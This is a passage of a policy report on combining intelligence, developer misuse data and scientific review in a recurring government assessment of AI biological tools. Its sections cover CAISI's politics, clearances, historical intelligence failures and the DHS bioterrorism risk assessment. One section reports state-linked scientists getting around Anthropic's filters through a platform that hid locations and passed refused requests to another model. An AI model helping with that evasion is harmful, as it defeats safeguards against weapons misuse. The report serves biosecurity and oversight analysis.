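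CAISI can bring people in without making them federal employees. NIST mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits, and both would suit specialists needed for two weeks at a time. But neither CAISI's Frontier Assessment team nor its Partnerships team was hiring, according to a page NIST (2026) updated on 30 September. The Partnerships team manages relations with universities, which an assessment of academic tools would depend on.

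Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will compete for some of the same people, since the Cabinet Office intends it to attract leading technical experts from industry and universities. The Lab could lend reviewers to the assessment, provided they did not rate its partners' tools.

### Political exposure

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

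In October the White House was planning to bring three senior CAISI officials under its own science and cyber directors, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others expect it to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

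Some evidence suggests that CAISI lacked influence before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as peripheral to the decision to restrict two Anthropic models, although its staff had apparently tested one of them days earlier. Moving closer to the White House could increase its influence, but does not restore publication. A recurring assessment loses much of its value if it is not published for a year, because readers can no longer follow the trend. A fixed term for the director and a written scoring manual would make the series less dependent on who is in charge.

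AISI has been more stable, but it is also close to ministers. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Parliament has had more difficulty reaching the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

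### Security clearance

Most biologists and engineers lack the security clearances that intelligence analysts already have. In Britain, Security Check clearance normally requires about five years' residence, and Developed Vetting, the higher level, about ten. The United States generally limits clearances to citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have special expertise. Employers in AI and biology recruit internationally, so these rules exclude many of the people an assessor would want. Wallich said that the slow and restrictive British process can stop experts who have not lived in the country for long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

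Vetting delays matter more for an assessment that runs to a timetable. If vetting took six months, an expert who applied at the start of a six-monthly update would be cleared too late to contribute to it, and could not help assess a tool due for release in eight weeks. A government therefore has to vet its panel before it needs the advice.

It can also reduce the number of people who need vetting. Reviewers score capability, maturity and availability mostly from published papers, which requires no clearance. Only the staff who combine those scores with intelligence, and a few scientists who can advise them, need clearance. If four of the 16 specialists were cleared, the other 12 places could go to anyone with the right knowledge.

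Some scientists who could get a clearance may not want one. In the United States, people with access to the most sensitive intelligence generally have to submit related writing for government review before publishing it, which is awkward for researchers who publish in the same field. They also cannot explain to colleagues why they reached a judgement. Agencies can make this reluctance worse. In 2003 the CIA met leading microbiologists at an unclassified session on scientific openness, then announced that its report on the meeting would be secret. Brickley's *CIA openness report to be classified?* describes a flurry of emails and a possible reversal of that decision.

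Working without clearances can also weaken an assessment. The National Academies examined Havana syndrome, the unexplained illnesses among US diplomats and spies, without seeing everything the intelligence agencies had collected. Officials told the NZ Herald that this had hampered the study. The government then gave clearances to outside scientists on two new panels so that they could see all the material.

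The nearest precedent for a standing panel on biology is the US Biological Sciences Experts Group, a body of scientists from outside government who advised the intelligence agencies on biological weapons. *Experts Advise IC on Classified Biosecurity Activities* (Aftergood, 2010) describes its founding plan, probably from 2006, which called for 12 members supported by a larger network of experts. The National Counterproliferation Center, part of the office of the Director of National Intelligence, managed the group, and a committee of agency representatives steered it. Members could help agencies design experiments, plan what information to collect and interpret the results, but could not collect intelligence or write intelligence analysis themselves.

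Much of this would suit an assessment of biological tools. Twelve people are too few to provide two reviewers for each of eight categories, but a larger network could supply the rest. Cleared scientists could tell an analyst whether a reported laboratory project was technically plausible, without taking over the analyst's job. But the limit on writing analysis should not extend to capability scores, which scientists are better qualified than intelligence officers to set.

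Nobody outside government can tell whether the group did good work. When the Federation of American Scientists asked for its records, the intelligence director's office replied that it could not disclose any facts about the group's actions or accomplishments (FAS 2010). A panel on biological tools could keep its advice secret and still publish its size, its members' fields, how often it met and whether anyone dissented. Scientists would then know more about the panel before joining, and legislators could at least check that it was meeting.

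## What intelligence can add, and where it has failed

Intelligence agencies can provide information or judgement, mostly secret, about who might misuse a tool, what they can do and what they are building. The security-cleared members of an assessment team would handle this intelligence input. Without it, assessors have to guess how likely an attempted attack is, though they may still be wrong when they have it. Western agencies badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, overlooked a Japanese cult that was trying to make such weapons, and described Iraqi mobile laboratories that did not exist.

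### What agencies can find out

Intelligence is one of four sources of evidence that an assessor might use, and each has a different blind spot.

| Source | Where the information comes from | Best evidence on | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open literature | Papers and released models | What tools can do | Unpublished tools and users' aims |
| Developers' misuse monitoring | Accounts and requests on a company's own service | What people ask a model to do | Tools that people download and run themselves |
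| Law-enforcement reports | Tip-offs, searches and interviews | Suspects the police have identified | Foreign states, and people nobody has reported |
| Intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, satellite images, foreign partners | Intent, secret purchases and state programmes | Small unknown groups, and weapons work hidden inside civilian research |

An agency might learn that a group wants to cause mass casualties, that it has recruited a microbiologist, or that a front company is buying laboratory equipment for it. The group's intent makes an attempt more likely. The recruitment changes which tools matter, because a trained scientist can use tools that are too difficult for the rest of the group. The purchases are weak evidence on their own, since a vaccine maker buys much of the same equipment.

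Agencies may also be the only source on unpublished tools. If a state laboratory secretly trained a model on its own measurements of pathogens, a defector or an intercepted message might reveal it. Sometimes there are public hints. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), the Chinese government regards genetic data as a national strategic resource and is tightening its control over the country's gene banks. A model trained on such data could, without outsiders knowing, outperform models trained on public data. But the same data are useful for medicine and farming, so the policy is not evidence of a weapons programme.

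### When the chance of an attempt changes the ranking

To estimate how much risk one tool adds, an assessor can apply the basic risk equation to each actor who might use the tool and add up the results:

added risk = sum over actors of (attempts per year) × (chance of success with the tool − chance without it) × consequence

Intelligence mainly informs the first term, and science the second. Suppose two tools each help a different actor, and a successful attack by either would do the same harm. Tool A raises a weak group's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.003, and the group makes 0.2 attempts a year. Tool B raises a strong actor's chance from 0.3 to 0.4, but this actor makes only 0.001 attempts a year.

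| | Attempts per year | Gain in chance of success | Extra successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, weak group | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| Tool B, strong actor | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Tool B, if the strong actor makes 0.01 attempts a year | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Tool A is four times as dangerous as tool B on the first estimate. If the strong actor instead makes 0.01 attempts a year, tool B is two and a half times as dangerous as tool A, even though neither tool has changed. An assessor who looked only at the science might rank tool B first in both cases, because it gives far more uplift.

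The ranking changes at 0.004 attempts a year, or one every 250 years, so an agency only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below that threshold. The historical record cannot show which. Even if no strong actor had made an attempt in 80 years, the true rate could be almost 0.04 a year at the usual 95% confidence level, nearly ten times the threshold.

The scientific term is no easier to measure for the weak group. A randomised trial would need about 16,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.001 to 0.003, roughly a hundred times as many as took part in the February 2026 laboratory trial. Experts would therefore have to estimate the scientific term too.

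The example also leaves out two ways the strong actor could matter more. First, a state might do much more harm than a weak group. If its attack were ten times as bad, tool B would rank first even at 0.001 attempts a year. Second, a tool might encourage an actor to try. If tool B raised the strong actor's attempts from 0.001 to 0.002 a year, it would add 0.0005 successful attacks a year instead of 0.0001, and would rank above tool A. Agencies are better placed than biologists to notice whether a new capability has renewed a government's interest in a weapon.

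### Getting secret information into the assessment

The simplest method is to send the agencies written questions. The assessor can ask, for example, whether a particular group has tried to recruit people with a particular skill, or whether any state programme is collecting the data that a certain kind of model needs. "Is this tool dangerous?" is a poor question because it requires an intelligence officer to judge the science. This method requires few clearances and suits a regular timetable. However, an agency that answers "we have no evidence" may have looked hard and found nothing, or may never have looked, so the assessor should also ask how much effort it has put into the subject.

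Assessors can also use expert elicitation to get probabilities from analysts, as the US government did for its bioterrorism risk assessment. An analyst might give a range for the chance that a particular state attempts an attack in the next five years. The numbers fit directly into the formula, but readers can mistake a guess for a measurement.

Another option is to place an analyst in the team. An analyst who sees the work every day can correct misunderstandings early, such as a biologist's belief that a group has no laboratory. But the analyst can also influence scores that should depend on science. Reviewers who hear that a hostile state is interested in a tool may become more impressed by its published results, so they should record their capability scores before the analyst tells them anything about possible users.

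The assessors could put the intelligence in a secret annex to a public or restricted assessment. US agencies do something similar with their annual threat assessment, publishing a text and offering policymakers more in a classified setting. An annex protects sources, but it can leave the two sets of readers with different rankings. In the example above, the public version might rank tool A first while the annex ranks tool B first, and officials could not explain to tool B's developers why they had become so concerned. They could at least publish how many ratings the intelligence had changed.

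A sensible routine would be to send written questions in every round and have one analyst work with the team. Elicitation takes more time, so the assessors could reserve it for cases where the ranking of two tools, or the choice of response, depends on the rate of attempts.

### What US agencies have published

American agencies have been warning about AI and biotechnology for several years, but their public statements contain little that an assessor could put into the formula. *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) described advances in the two fields as a major focus of that year's threat assessment. The agencies thought both were spreading so fast that companies and governments would struggle to shape norms for their use. Defense One (2026) found that AI was much more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in the previous two, and that the 2026 assessment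 presented it as affecting every other threat.

Intelligence assessments have given more attention to AI, but not to its connection with biology. In the 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) discussed AI and weapons of mass destruction separately, with no mention of biology in the first discussion or of AI in the second. The closest it came to connecting them was a warning that advances in biotechnology, including bioinformatics and synthetic biology, could lead to new biological threats. It also acknowledged that dual-use technologies make weapons programmes harder to detect, so assessors would be asking intelligence agencies for help with programmes that are especially hard to detect.

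The assessment is more useful on potential attackers. The agencies judged that China, North Korea and Russia probably keep the ability to produce and use traditional biological agents. They also judged that most states with chemical and biological programmes developed the weapons for limited uses, such as targeted killings, though some have pursued larger stocks for the battlefield. The intended use affects both the rate of attempts and the consequence term, because a state that wants to kill one exile might try more often than a state planning a mass attack but would do far less harm each time. The agencies considered al-Qaeda and ISIS much weaker than at their peaks and thought lone attackers were the most likely terrorists to strike inside the United States.

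The agencies mainly looked at the following year, which is too short for this purpose. Once developers publish a model's weights, people can use them for decades, and in that time a government may change its aims or a new group may form. An assessor would have to ask for a longer forecast, and the agencies would have less evidence for it.

The most direct public statement came from the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who told Congress in the *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Kruse, 2025) that several new open-source AI tools for computational biology had become available over the previous year and improved adversaries' dual-use capabilities in chemistry and biology. The public text gives no evidence that any adversary had used one. The agency may have classified evidence of use, or it may have reasoned that a tool anyone can download must help anyone who wants a weapon. The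 history of the subject gives good reason to check which explanation is correct.

### A study for the intelligence director's office

The US National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, commissioned a study from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The resulting report, *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024), compared how far chatbots and specialised biological tools would help an untrained amateur, a terrorist group, a disgruntled graduate student and a state obtain or create a harmful agent. It did not cover how an attacker would release the agent.

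They found that the two kinds of AI help different people. Chatbots could teach an amateur or a terrorist group some basics but would be of little use to a graduate student or state scientist who already knew more. The specialised tools were too difficult for the amateur and probably for the terrorist group. A skilled student could run them but would still be working alone and in secret, with designs that failed at least half the time. States would benefit most, mainly by saving time, possibly years on the most ambitious projects.

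For every type of actor, hands-on skill, equipment and materials limited what AI could achieve. Even MITRE's computational biologists needed up to 80 hours of work to set up some of the protein-design tools.

The team proposed that the government put a standard set of questions about each tool to experts in biosecurity, AI and biotechnology with different levels of experience. The questions cover who can get the tool, how much training it takes, what data and computing it needs, how accurate its results are and how easily a laboratory could produce them. They also cover whether the tool connects directly to laboratory equipment, and who developed it and where. Most of these overlap with the Global Risk Index's scores for maturity and availability. Intelligence could help answer the last question, for example by revealing that a university group had a military sponsor.

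LaLonde and colleagues also listed developments that should prompt a new look at the risks, including chatbots linked to biological tools, biological tools combined with robotics, wider use of benchtop DNA synthesisers, and accuracy above 90% for certain prediction tools. They recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

The first of those developments has since happened with AI agents, so the judgement that a terrorist group could not use specialised tools is due for review. Better access to software would still not remove the need for laboratory skill, so the change may matter less than it seems.

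Although an intelligence office paid for the study, the published version deals almost entirely with the second term of the formula. It uses invented types of actors and does not estimate how many such people exist or how often they might try. An agency could add those estimates in secret without redoing the scientific work.

### Three failures

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be part of the civilian pharmaceutical industry. Western intelligence agencies had reasons for suspicion, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation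 plausible for years. The agencies learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show what the scientists inside were trying to do. The agencies learned more from one well-placed person than from years of technical collection. An AI model would be even easier to hide, since it needs no distinctive building. A government that wants to know about secret biological models will probably depend on human sources too, and it cannot count on them to come forward in time for the next six-monthly assessment.

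Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. It had previously tried several times to spread biological agents, with no known deaths. The cult had money, university-trained scientists and followers abroad, and it bought equipment in several countries, including the United States. Yet US Senate investigators found later in 1995 that American intelligence agencies had given it almost no attention.

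The formula's sum leaves out any group that nobody has noticed, however dangerous it is. Assessors can reduce this error by adding an "unknown group" to the list of actors and basing its rate of attempts on history instead of current intelligence. That rate would be very uncertain, but closer to the truth than zero.

The Iraq case went wrong in the opposite direction. An Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Americans, who gave him the code name Curveball but did not question him themselves before the war. Analysts took the technical detail in his account as a sign that it was true. US Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003.

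Powell cited four sources. Curveball was the most important, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned that another was a fabricator. After the invasion, American troops found two trailers that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency at first called evidence of the programme. The official search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded in 2004 that they were almost certainly for filling weather balloons with hydrogen. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

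In their work on biology, intelligence agencies missed a state programme and a terrorist group, then reported facilities that did not exist. Because the agencies erred in both directions, an assessor cannot correct for their mistakes by raising or lowering every estimate. These three famous failures are not a fair sample of the agencies' work, since many of their successes remain secret.

### Technology and hands-on skill

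Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security who interviewed analysts and scientists, traced some of these mistakes to how analysts think about technology. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she argued that analysts tended to assume biotechnology was advancing steadily and making weapons easier to build everywhere, and that they gave too little thought to the people who would have to make the technology work. In the Iraqi case, analysts concentrated on whether mobile laboratories were technically possible and looked less closely at whether Iraq had a team that could run them reliably.

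Vogel also studied an experiment that had alarmed many security experts. Scientists in New York announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Vogel found in the laboratory that the work depended on skills the scientists had built up over many years. The paper did not convey those skills, and its published method made the work look like something others could copy.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion from interviews with former weapons scientists and the histories of several programmes. One Soviet plant had written instructions and experienced staff from older sites but still took years to reproduce an agent those sites already made. Organisation mattered as much as individual skill. Scientists learn from colleagues, and secrecy makes that harder because it splits teams and discourages people from admitting problems.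 Aum Shinrikyo had several of these difficulties despite being well funded.

This research suggests that agencies could ask whether the same people have worked together for several years, whether any of them has handled similar organisms, and how the group's leaders respond to failure, as well as what the group has bought or downloaded. These facts are harder to collect than purchase records, but they may be better indicators of the group's chance of success.

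The argument has limits. The Soviet Union overcame the barriers, and Western analysts misjudged it partly because they underestimated its scientists' abilities. The need for hands-on skill is also a much weaker constraint on states that already employ experienced virologists, and AI agents and automated laboratories might eventually replace some of that skill. Assessors should therefore estimate skill separately for each actor and revisit the estimates when new trial results are published. If they lowered every actor's estimated risk by the same amount to account for hands-on skill, they would probably underestimate the risk from states.

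### Analytic standards and their limits

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, the US intelligence community adopted common standards for analysis, first issued in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and express uncertainty clearly. The directive also distinguishes likelihood from confidence. For example, an analyst may think that a laboratory is probably part of a weapons programme but have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence comes from one source.

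A shared scale assigns numerical ranges to words for likelihood. On the American scale, "likely" or "probable" means 55–80% and "almost no chance" means 1–5%. On the similar British scale, "remote chance" covers everything up to about 5%. These scales work well for questions such as whether a programme exists, but they are too coarse for rare attacks. In the example of the two tools, the ranking depended on whether the strong actor made 0.001 or 0.01 attempts a year, and a British analyst would describe both as a remote chance. Assessors of rare attacks should ask for numbers or use a scale with several steps below 1%.

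Agencies do not always keep to the scale in public. In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that China "most likely possesses capabilities relevant to" chemical and biological warfare, although "most likely" is not one of the standard terms. A year later the agencies wrote that China "probably possesses" such capabilities, which is a stronger claim because it drops "relevant to". Readers cannot tell whether the agencies had learned something new or had only edited the sentence. A recurring assessment would need fixed wording, with a note on any change.

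Stating a confidence level helps only if it is justified and if people who repeat the judgement include it. In their October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the agencies wrongly stated with "high confidence" that the country was continuing its biological weapons programme. In January 2025 the CIA said that it favoured a research-related origin for COVID-19 over a natural one, but with low confidence. The conclusion appeared in the public threat assessment two months later without the confidence level. An assessor who bases a rating on an agency's judgement should also record the agency's confidence in it.

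Two reports from the same origin can look like confirmation, so it is worth checking their sources. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a state institute is working on weapons, and each report of such work is five times as likely if the work is happening as if it is not. One report raises the chance to about 5%. A second, independent report raises it to about 20%, but if the second only repeats the first, the chance should stay at about 5%. Agencies often cannot tell whether reports are independent when a foreign service protects its source, as Germany did with Curveball. An assessor outside the agencies is even less able to tell, and should at least ask how many independent sources support a judgement.

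Recording dissent can preserve a correct minority view. In the 2002 estimate, US Air Force intelligence correctly doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents. The dissent did not stop others from repeating the claim, and the judgement on mobile laboratories drew no similar objection. When every agency relies on the same source, they may all agree and be wrong. Someone, preferably a scientist who was not involved in the original judgement, therefore has to argue the other side deliberately.

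### What developers see

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, which is evidence that agencies lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used its models for biological research that could also support weapons development. The company believes no private firm had published such evidence before.

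In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed potentially dangerous virus research by apparently civilian scientists at a military institute. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform hid its users' location and passed refused requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

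The other cases varied in how much the models helped. In one, the filters restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimated that their help was mostly clerical. In another, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The remaining two involved toxins and had mainly medical aims. In one of these, the researcher asked the model to describe the materials vaguely in progress reports to a national research programme.

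The cases show that scientists at some state-linked institutions want American models for sensitive biology and will work around restrictions to use them. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That headline goes further than the evidence, even with the word "possible". Anthropic did not regard the cases as a sign that biological threats aided by its models were imminent.

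Concealment can be weak evidence of a weapons programme, because anyone in a blocked region has to hide their location to use the service. Suppose one in 100 sensitive projects on such a platform serves a weapons programme, and that 90% of those projects and half of the innocent ones conceal something. Learning that a project involves concealment then raises the chance that it serves a weapons programme from 1% to only about 1.8%. Asking for a vague description in an official report is more unusual, so it would be stronger evidence, though scientists also do this to protect unpublished work.

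An innocent explanation from the scientist does not settle the matter either, because a user can be honest about a project without knowing what it is for. Anthropic notes that Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Establishing a project's purpose requires knowing who funds the research, who receives the results and what else the institute does, and intelligence agencies are more likely than an AI company to learn this.

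The number of cases is also hard to turn into a rate. In one 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for misuse. None was an attempted attack, so an assessor should not count them in the first term of the formula. The search covered only Anthropic's customers, so it would have missed any scientists who used a rival's model or one they ran themselves.

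This last gap is much larger for AI biological tools than for chatbots, because few of the tools are available only through the developer's own interface. When people download the weights, the developer has no record of what they do next. If a chatbot company's agent operates the tool, the company may see part of the activity, unless it has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

A company may also want to ban a suspicious user's account when an agency would prefer to watch it and learn who is behind it. In its first case, Anthropic learned more about the platform after the operator returned, including that the research had moved beyond a funding proposal. A government could agree with companies in advance which cases they should report before acting, and how quickly the agency must reply, so that a request to wait does not leave a dangerous user online indefinitely.

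An assessor who receives a report like Anthropic's should first use it to decide what to ask the agencies. For the grant application, the obvious question is whether the military institute has any link to a weapons programme. Until an agency answers, the assessor could raise the estimate of what the institute's scientists can do, because the company has seen their work, but leave unchanged the estimate of how often they might attempt an attack.

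## Lessons from earlier government assessments that used intelligence

The US government tried to combine scientific and intelligence judgements in its recurring Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, first completed in 2006. This is the closest precedent for an assessment of AI biological tools that uses secret information. Reviewers criticised its method, and auditors found that many of the officials it was meant for made little use of it. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also draws on intelligence, but the government publishes part of the results. The US review of dangerous pathogens is an example of a recurring assessment with direct legal force.

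### The US Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

A presidential directive of April 2004 told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. DHS hired Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, to do the work. The first assessment ranked 27 natural pathogens and one engineered to resist several drugs (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*).

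DHS borrowed its method from studies of nuclear reactor safety. An event tree divides an attack into stages and gives each possible outcome at a stage a probability. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review, counts 17 stages. At five of them the authorities might stop or detect the attack, and the other 12 represent the attackers' decisions, such as how often to try and which target and agent to choose. A complete path through the tree is a scenario:

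scenario's contribution to risk = product of the probabilities along the path × expected deaths

Suppose a tree has only three stages. The attackers choose a particular target with probability 0.2, choose a particular agent with probability 0.1, and escape detection with probability 0.5. This scenario has a probability of 0.01, so if it would kill 1,000 people, it adds 10 expected deaths.

The real trees were far larger. DHS built one for each of the 28 agents, and each tree had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more. To reflect uncertainty about the probabilities, the software drew 500 random versions of each tree. DHS then reported each agent's share of the total risk as a mean and a range.

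It is not entirely clear who supplied the probabilities. In its rebuttal of the review, DHS (2008) said they came from intelligence analysts, who had first discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. The National Academies understood that most of the experts worked for Battelle. Both accounts could be true if the two groups judged different stages.

Expert judgements had a large effect on the ranking. The experts gave the three agents they thought attackers were most likely to choose a combined probability of 80%. DHS did not show these probabilities on its charts, so readers could not tell whether an agent ranked high because it was deadly or because experts expected terrorists to choose it. DHS listed intelligence and terrorists' preferences among the three main gaps in its knowledge.

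DHS repeated the assessment in 2008 and 2010 and extended the approach to other weapons. It assessed chemical risks in 2008 and 2010, combined the different types of risk in 2008 and 2011, and planned a first radiological and nuclear assessment for 2011. These dates come from *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. By 2011, DHS planned to update the assessments every four years instead of every two.

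Other departments became more involved over time. The health department saw the 2006 assessment only as a finished draft. For later rounds, DHS set up working groups with other agencies, including one where intelligence experts could supply and check threat information. But DHS officials told GAO that cooperation depended on personal relationships. They drafted a charter for one group in late 2010 and abandoned it within months.

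### How officials used the results

The rankings had a clear role in buying vaccines and treatments, according to *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, a government web page archived in December 2020. DHS reviewed the intelligence on each of the highest-ranked agents and modelled a plausible attack to estimate how many people it would expose. The health department used this estimate to work out the effect on public health and decide whether to buy a countermeasure with money from a special reserve fund.

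By 2011 DHS had completed 17 of these threat assessments, and 14 agents had been formally declared threats to national security. The rankings cannot have prompted all of the assessments, because DHS began them in 2004, two years before the first ranking.

Planners inside DHS used the results much less. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004. These had directly informed only two of the department's 12 response plans. Officials said the assessments had provided background for seven others but could not document how. Officials had not used the assessments for the remaining three plans, and for two of those plans they had not known the assessments existed.

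GAO also looked at seven of the department's capabilities for detecting or responding to an attack. The assessments had directly informed one, by confirming that the BioWatch detection programme could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk. Officials said the assessments had partly informed five others, but GAO could verify this for only two of the five.

A lack of records does not prove that planners ignored the results. GAO found the response plans generally consistent with the assessments, but planners could have reached the same conclusions from other sources. The clearest failure, which a better model would not have fixed, is that some planners had never heard of the assessments.

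GAO recommended written guidance on when and how officials should consider the assessments. DHS agreed, but told GAO in April 2016 that it had put the guidance on indefinite hold because it first wanted to develop tools for estimating how much each of 102 programmes could reduce the risk. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. The web page archived in 2020 still described the assessments as mandatory, but DHS has said little publicly about later rounds.

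### The 2008 review

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the 2006 assessment. In a 2007 interim report, a 13-member committee called the method "adequate but incomplete." The final report, *A Call for Change* (National Academies, 2008), was much harsher. One of its chapters, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, recommends that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS has corrected the assessment's faults. The committee thought the rankings were probably biased by an unknown amount.

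One fault was that DHS reported only each agent's share of the total risk. Suppose three agents have expected deaths of 60, 30 and 10. If better detection cut these to 20, 10 and 3.3, the shares would still be 60%, 30% and 10%, and officials reading the results would see no benefit from it. DHS replied that its White House customer wanted relative rankings, and that removing the conversion to shares took only the "push of a button". If so, DHS could have supplied both sets of figures.

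The committee also found a mistake in the calculation of repeat attacks. If a first attack succeeds and each further one succeeds with probability λ until the authorities stop the series, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 ÷ (1 − λ). When λ is 0.9, the expected number is 10, but the formula in the 2006 assessment gave about 1.25 and a corrected version from Battelle gave 91. DHS admitted the original error and said it would have changed absolute risk by a factor of two but had no effect on the relative rankings.

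DHS had also asked experts for a range around each probability, which the committee thought unnecessary because expected harm depends only on the average. If a probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 and the attack would kill 100 people, the expected number of deaths is 20, the same as if the probability were known to be 0.2. DHS answered that leaders needed to see how uncertain the results were. Ranges can also show where better intelligence might change a decision, but that justifies collecting them only for the few probabilities that affect a ranking, not for thousands.

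DHS reasonably objected that the outside scientists who checked the committee's report before publication could not read the classified assessment, so they had to rely on the committee's description of it. DHS said that description contained errors, and accused the committee of criticising a disease model proposed for 2008 instead of the one used in 2006.

Experts with no connection to the dispute were also hard to find. DHS commissioned a poll of leading risk analysts, who disagreed about whether the department's method was acceptable. The experts listed with the poll include Vicki Bier, who had reviewed the committee's report, and John Garrick, who had overseen that review.

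### When attackers change their plans

The committee's most serious objection was that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities. Fixed probabilities work for the failure of a reactor valve, but terrorists can look at a country's defences and choose a different attack.

Suppose attackers can choose between option A, which would cause harm of 100, and option B, which would cause harm of 80. Experts give these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so expected harm is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98. A new defence then cuts the harm from A to 10. If the probabilities stay the same, expected harm falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17. But attackers who always pick the most harmful option would switch from A to B, so harm would fall only from 100 to 80.

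The error can lead a government to buy the wrong defence. Suppose it could spend the same money on a broader defence that cuts the harm from either option to 60.

| Defence | Harm from A | Harm from B | Expected harm with fixed probabilities | Harm if attackers pick the worst option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 98 | 100 |
| Against A only | 10 | 80 | 17 | 80 |
| Against both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

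With fixed probabilities, the narrow defence looks far better. Against attackers who adapt, the broad one is better.

The committee proposed three ways to model such attackers. The first replaces the random events that represent terrorists' decisions with choices that maximise expected damage. In the second, the government chooses its defences, the attackers observe them and choose the most damaging attack, and the government responds with what it has left. The software looks for the set of defences that minimises the damage from this worst case. The third uses game theory and repeats the calculation with many random estimates of harm, to see how often each defence performs best. The committee also suggested having people play the attackers in exercises, which could reveal options the modellers had missed.

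DHS objected that these models assume terrorists know which attack would do the most harm. Even the US government, with years of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict this. A realistic model would need to include what attackers believe about each option, and DHS doubted that intelligence agencies could find that out. Terrorists may also have aims other than killing as many people as possible.

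This is a good argument against assuming that attackers always find the worst option, but it does not justify fixed probabilities. DHS said the analysts had already taken terrorists' intelligence into account, but their estimates reflected the defences that existed at the time. To compare new defences, DHS would have had to ask the analysts again how attackers would respond to each one.

In the example, let q be the chance that attackers use option B once the narrow defence is in place. Expected harm is then 10 × (1 − q) + 80 × q, or 10 + 70q. The narrow defence leads to less expected harm than the broad one if q is below about 71%. An assessor therefore only needs to ask intelligence analysts whether the chance of a switch is above or below that figure, and does not have to decide whether attackers are perfectly rational.

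Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, also compared the method to estimating the risk of the September 11 attacks in advance. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choices of target and weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This comparison is less convincing than the example above, because any single detailed plot is improbable and an event tree therefore adds up the risk from many of them. The multiplication is misleading only if the tree leaves out important plots or the experts' probabilities are too low.

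### Britain's National Security Risk Assessment

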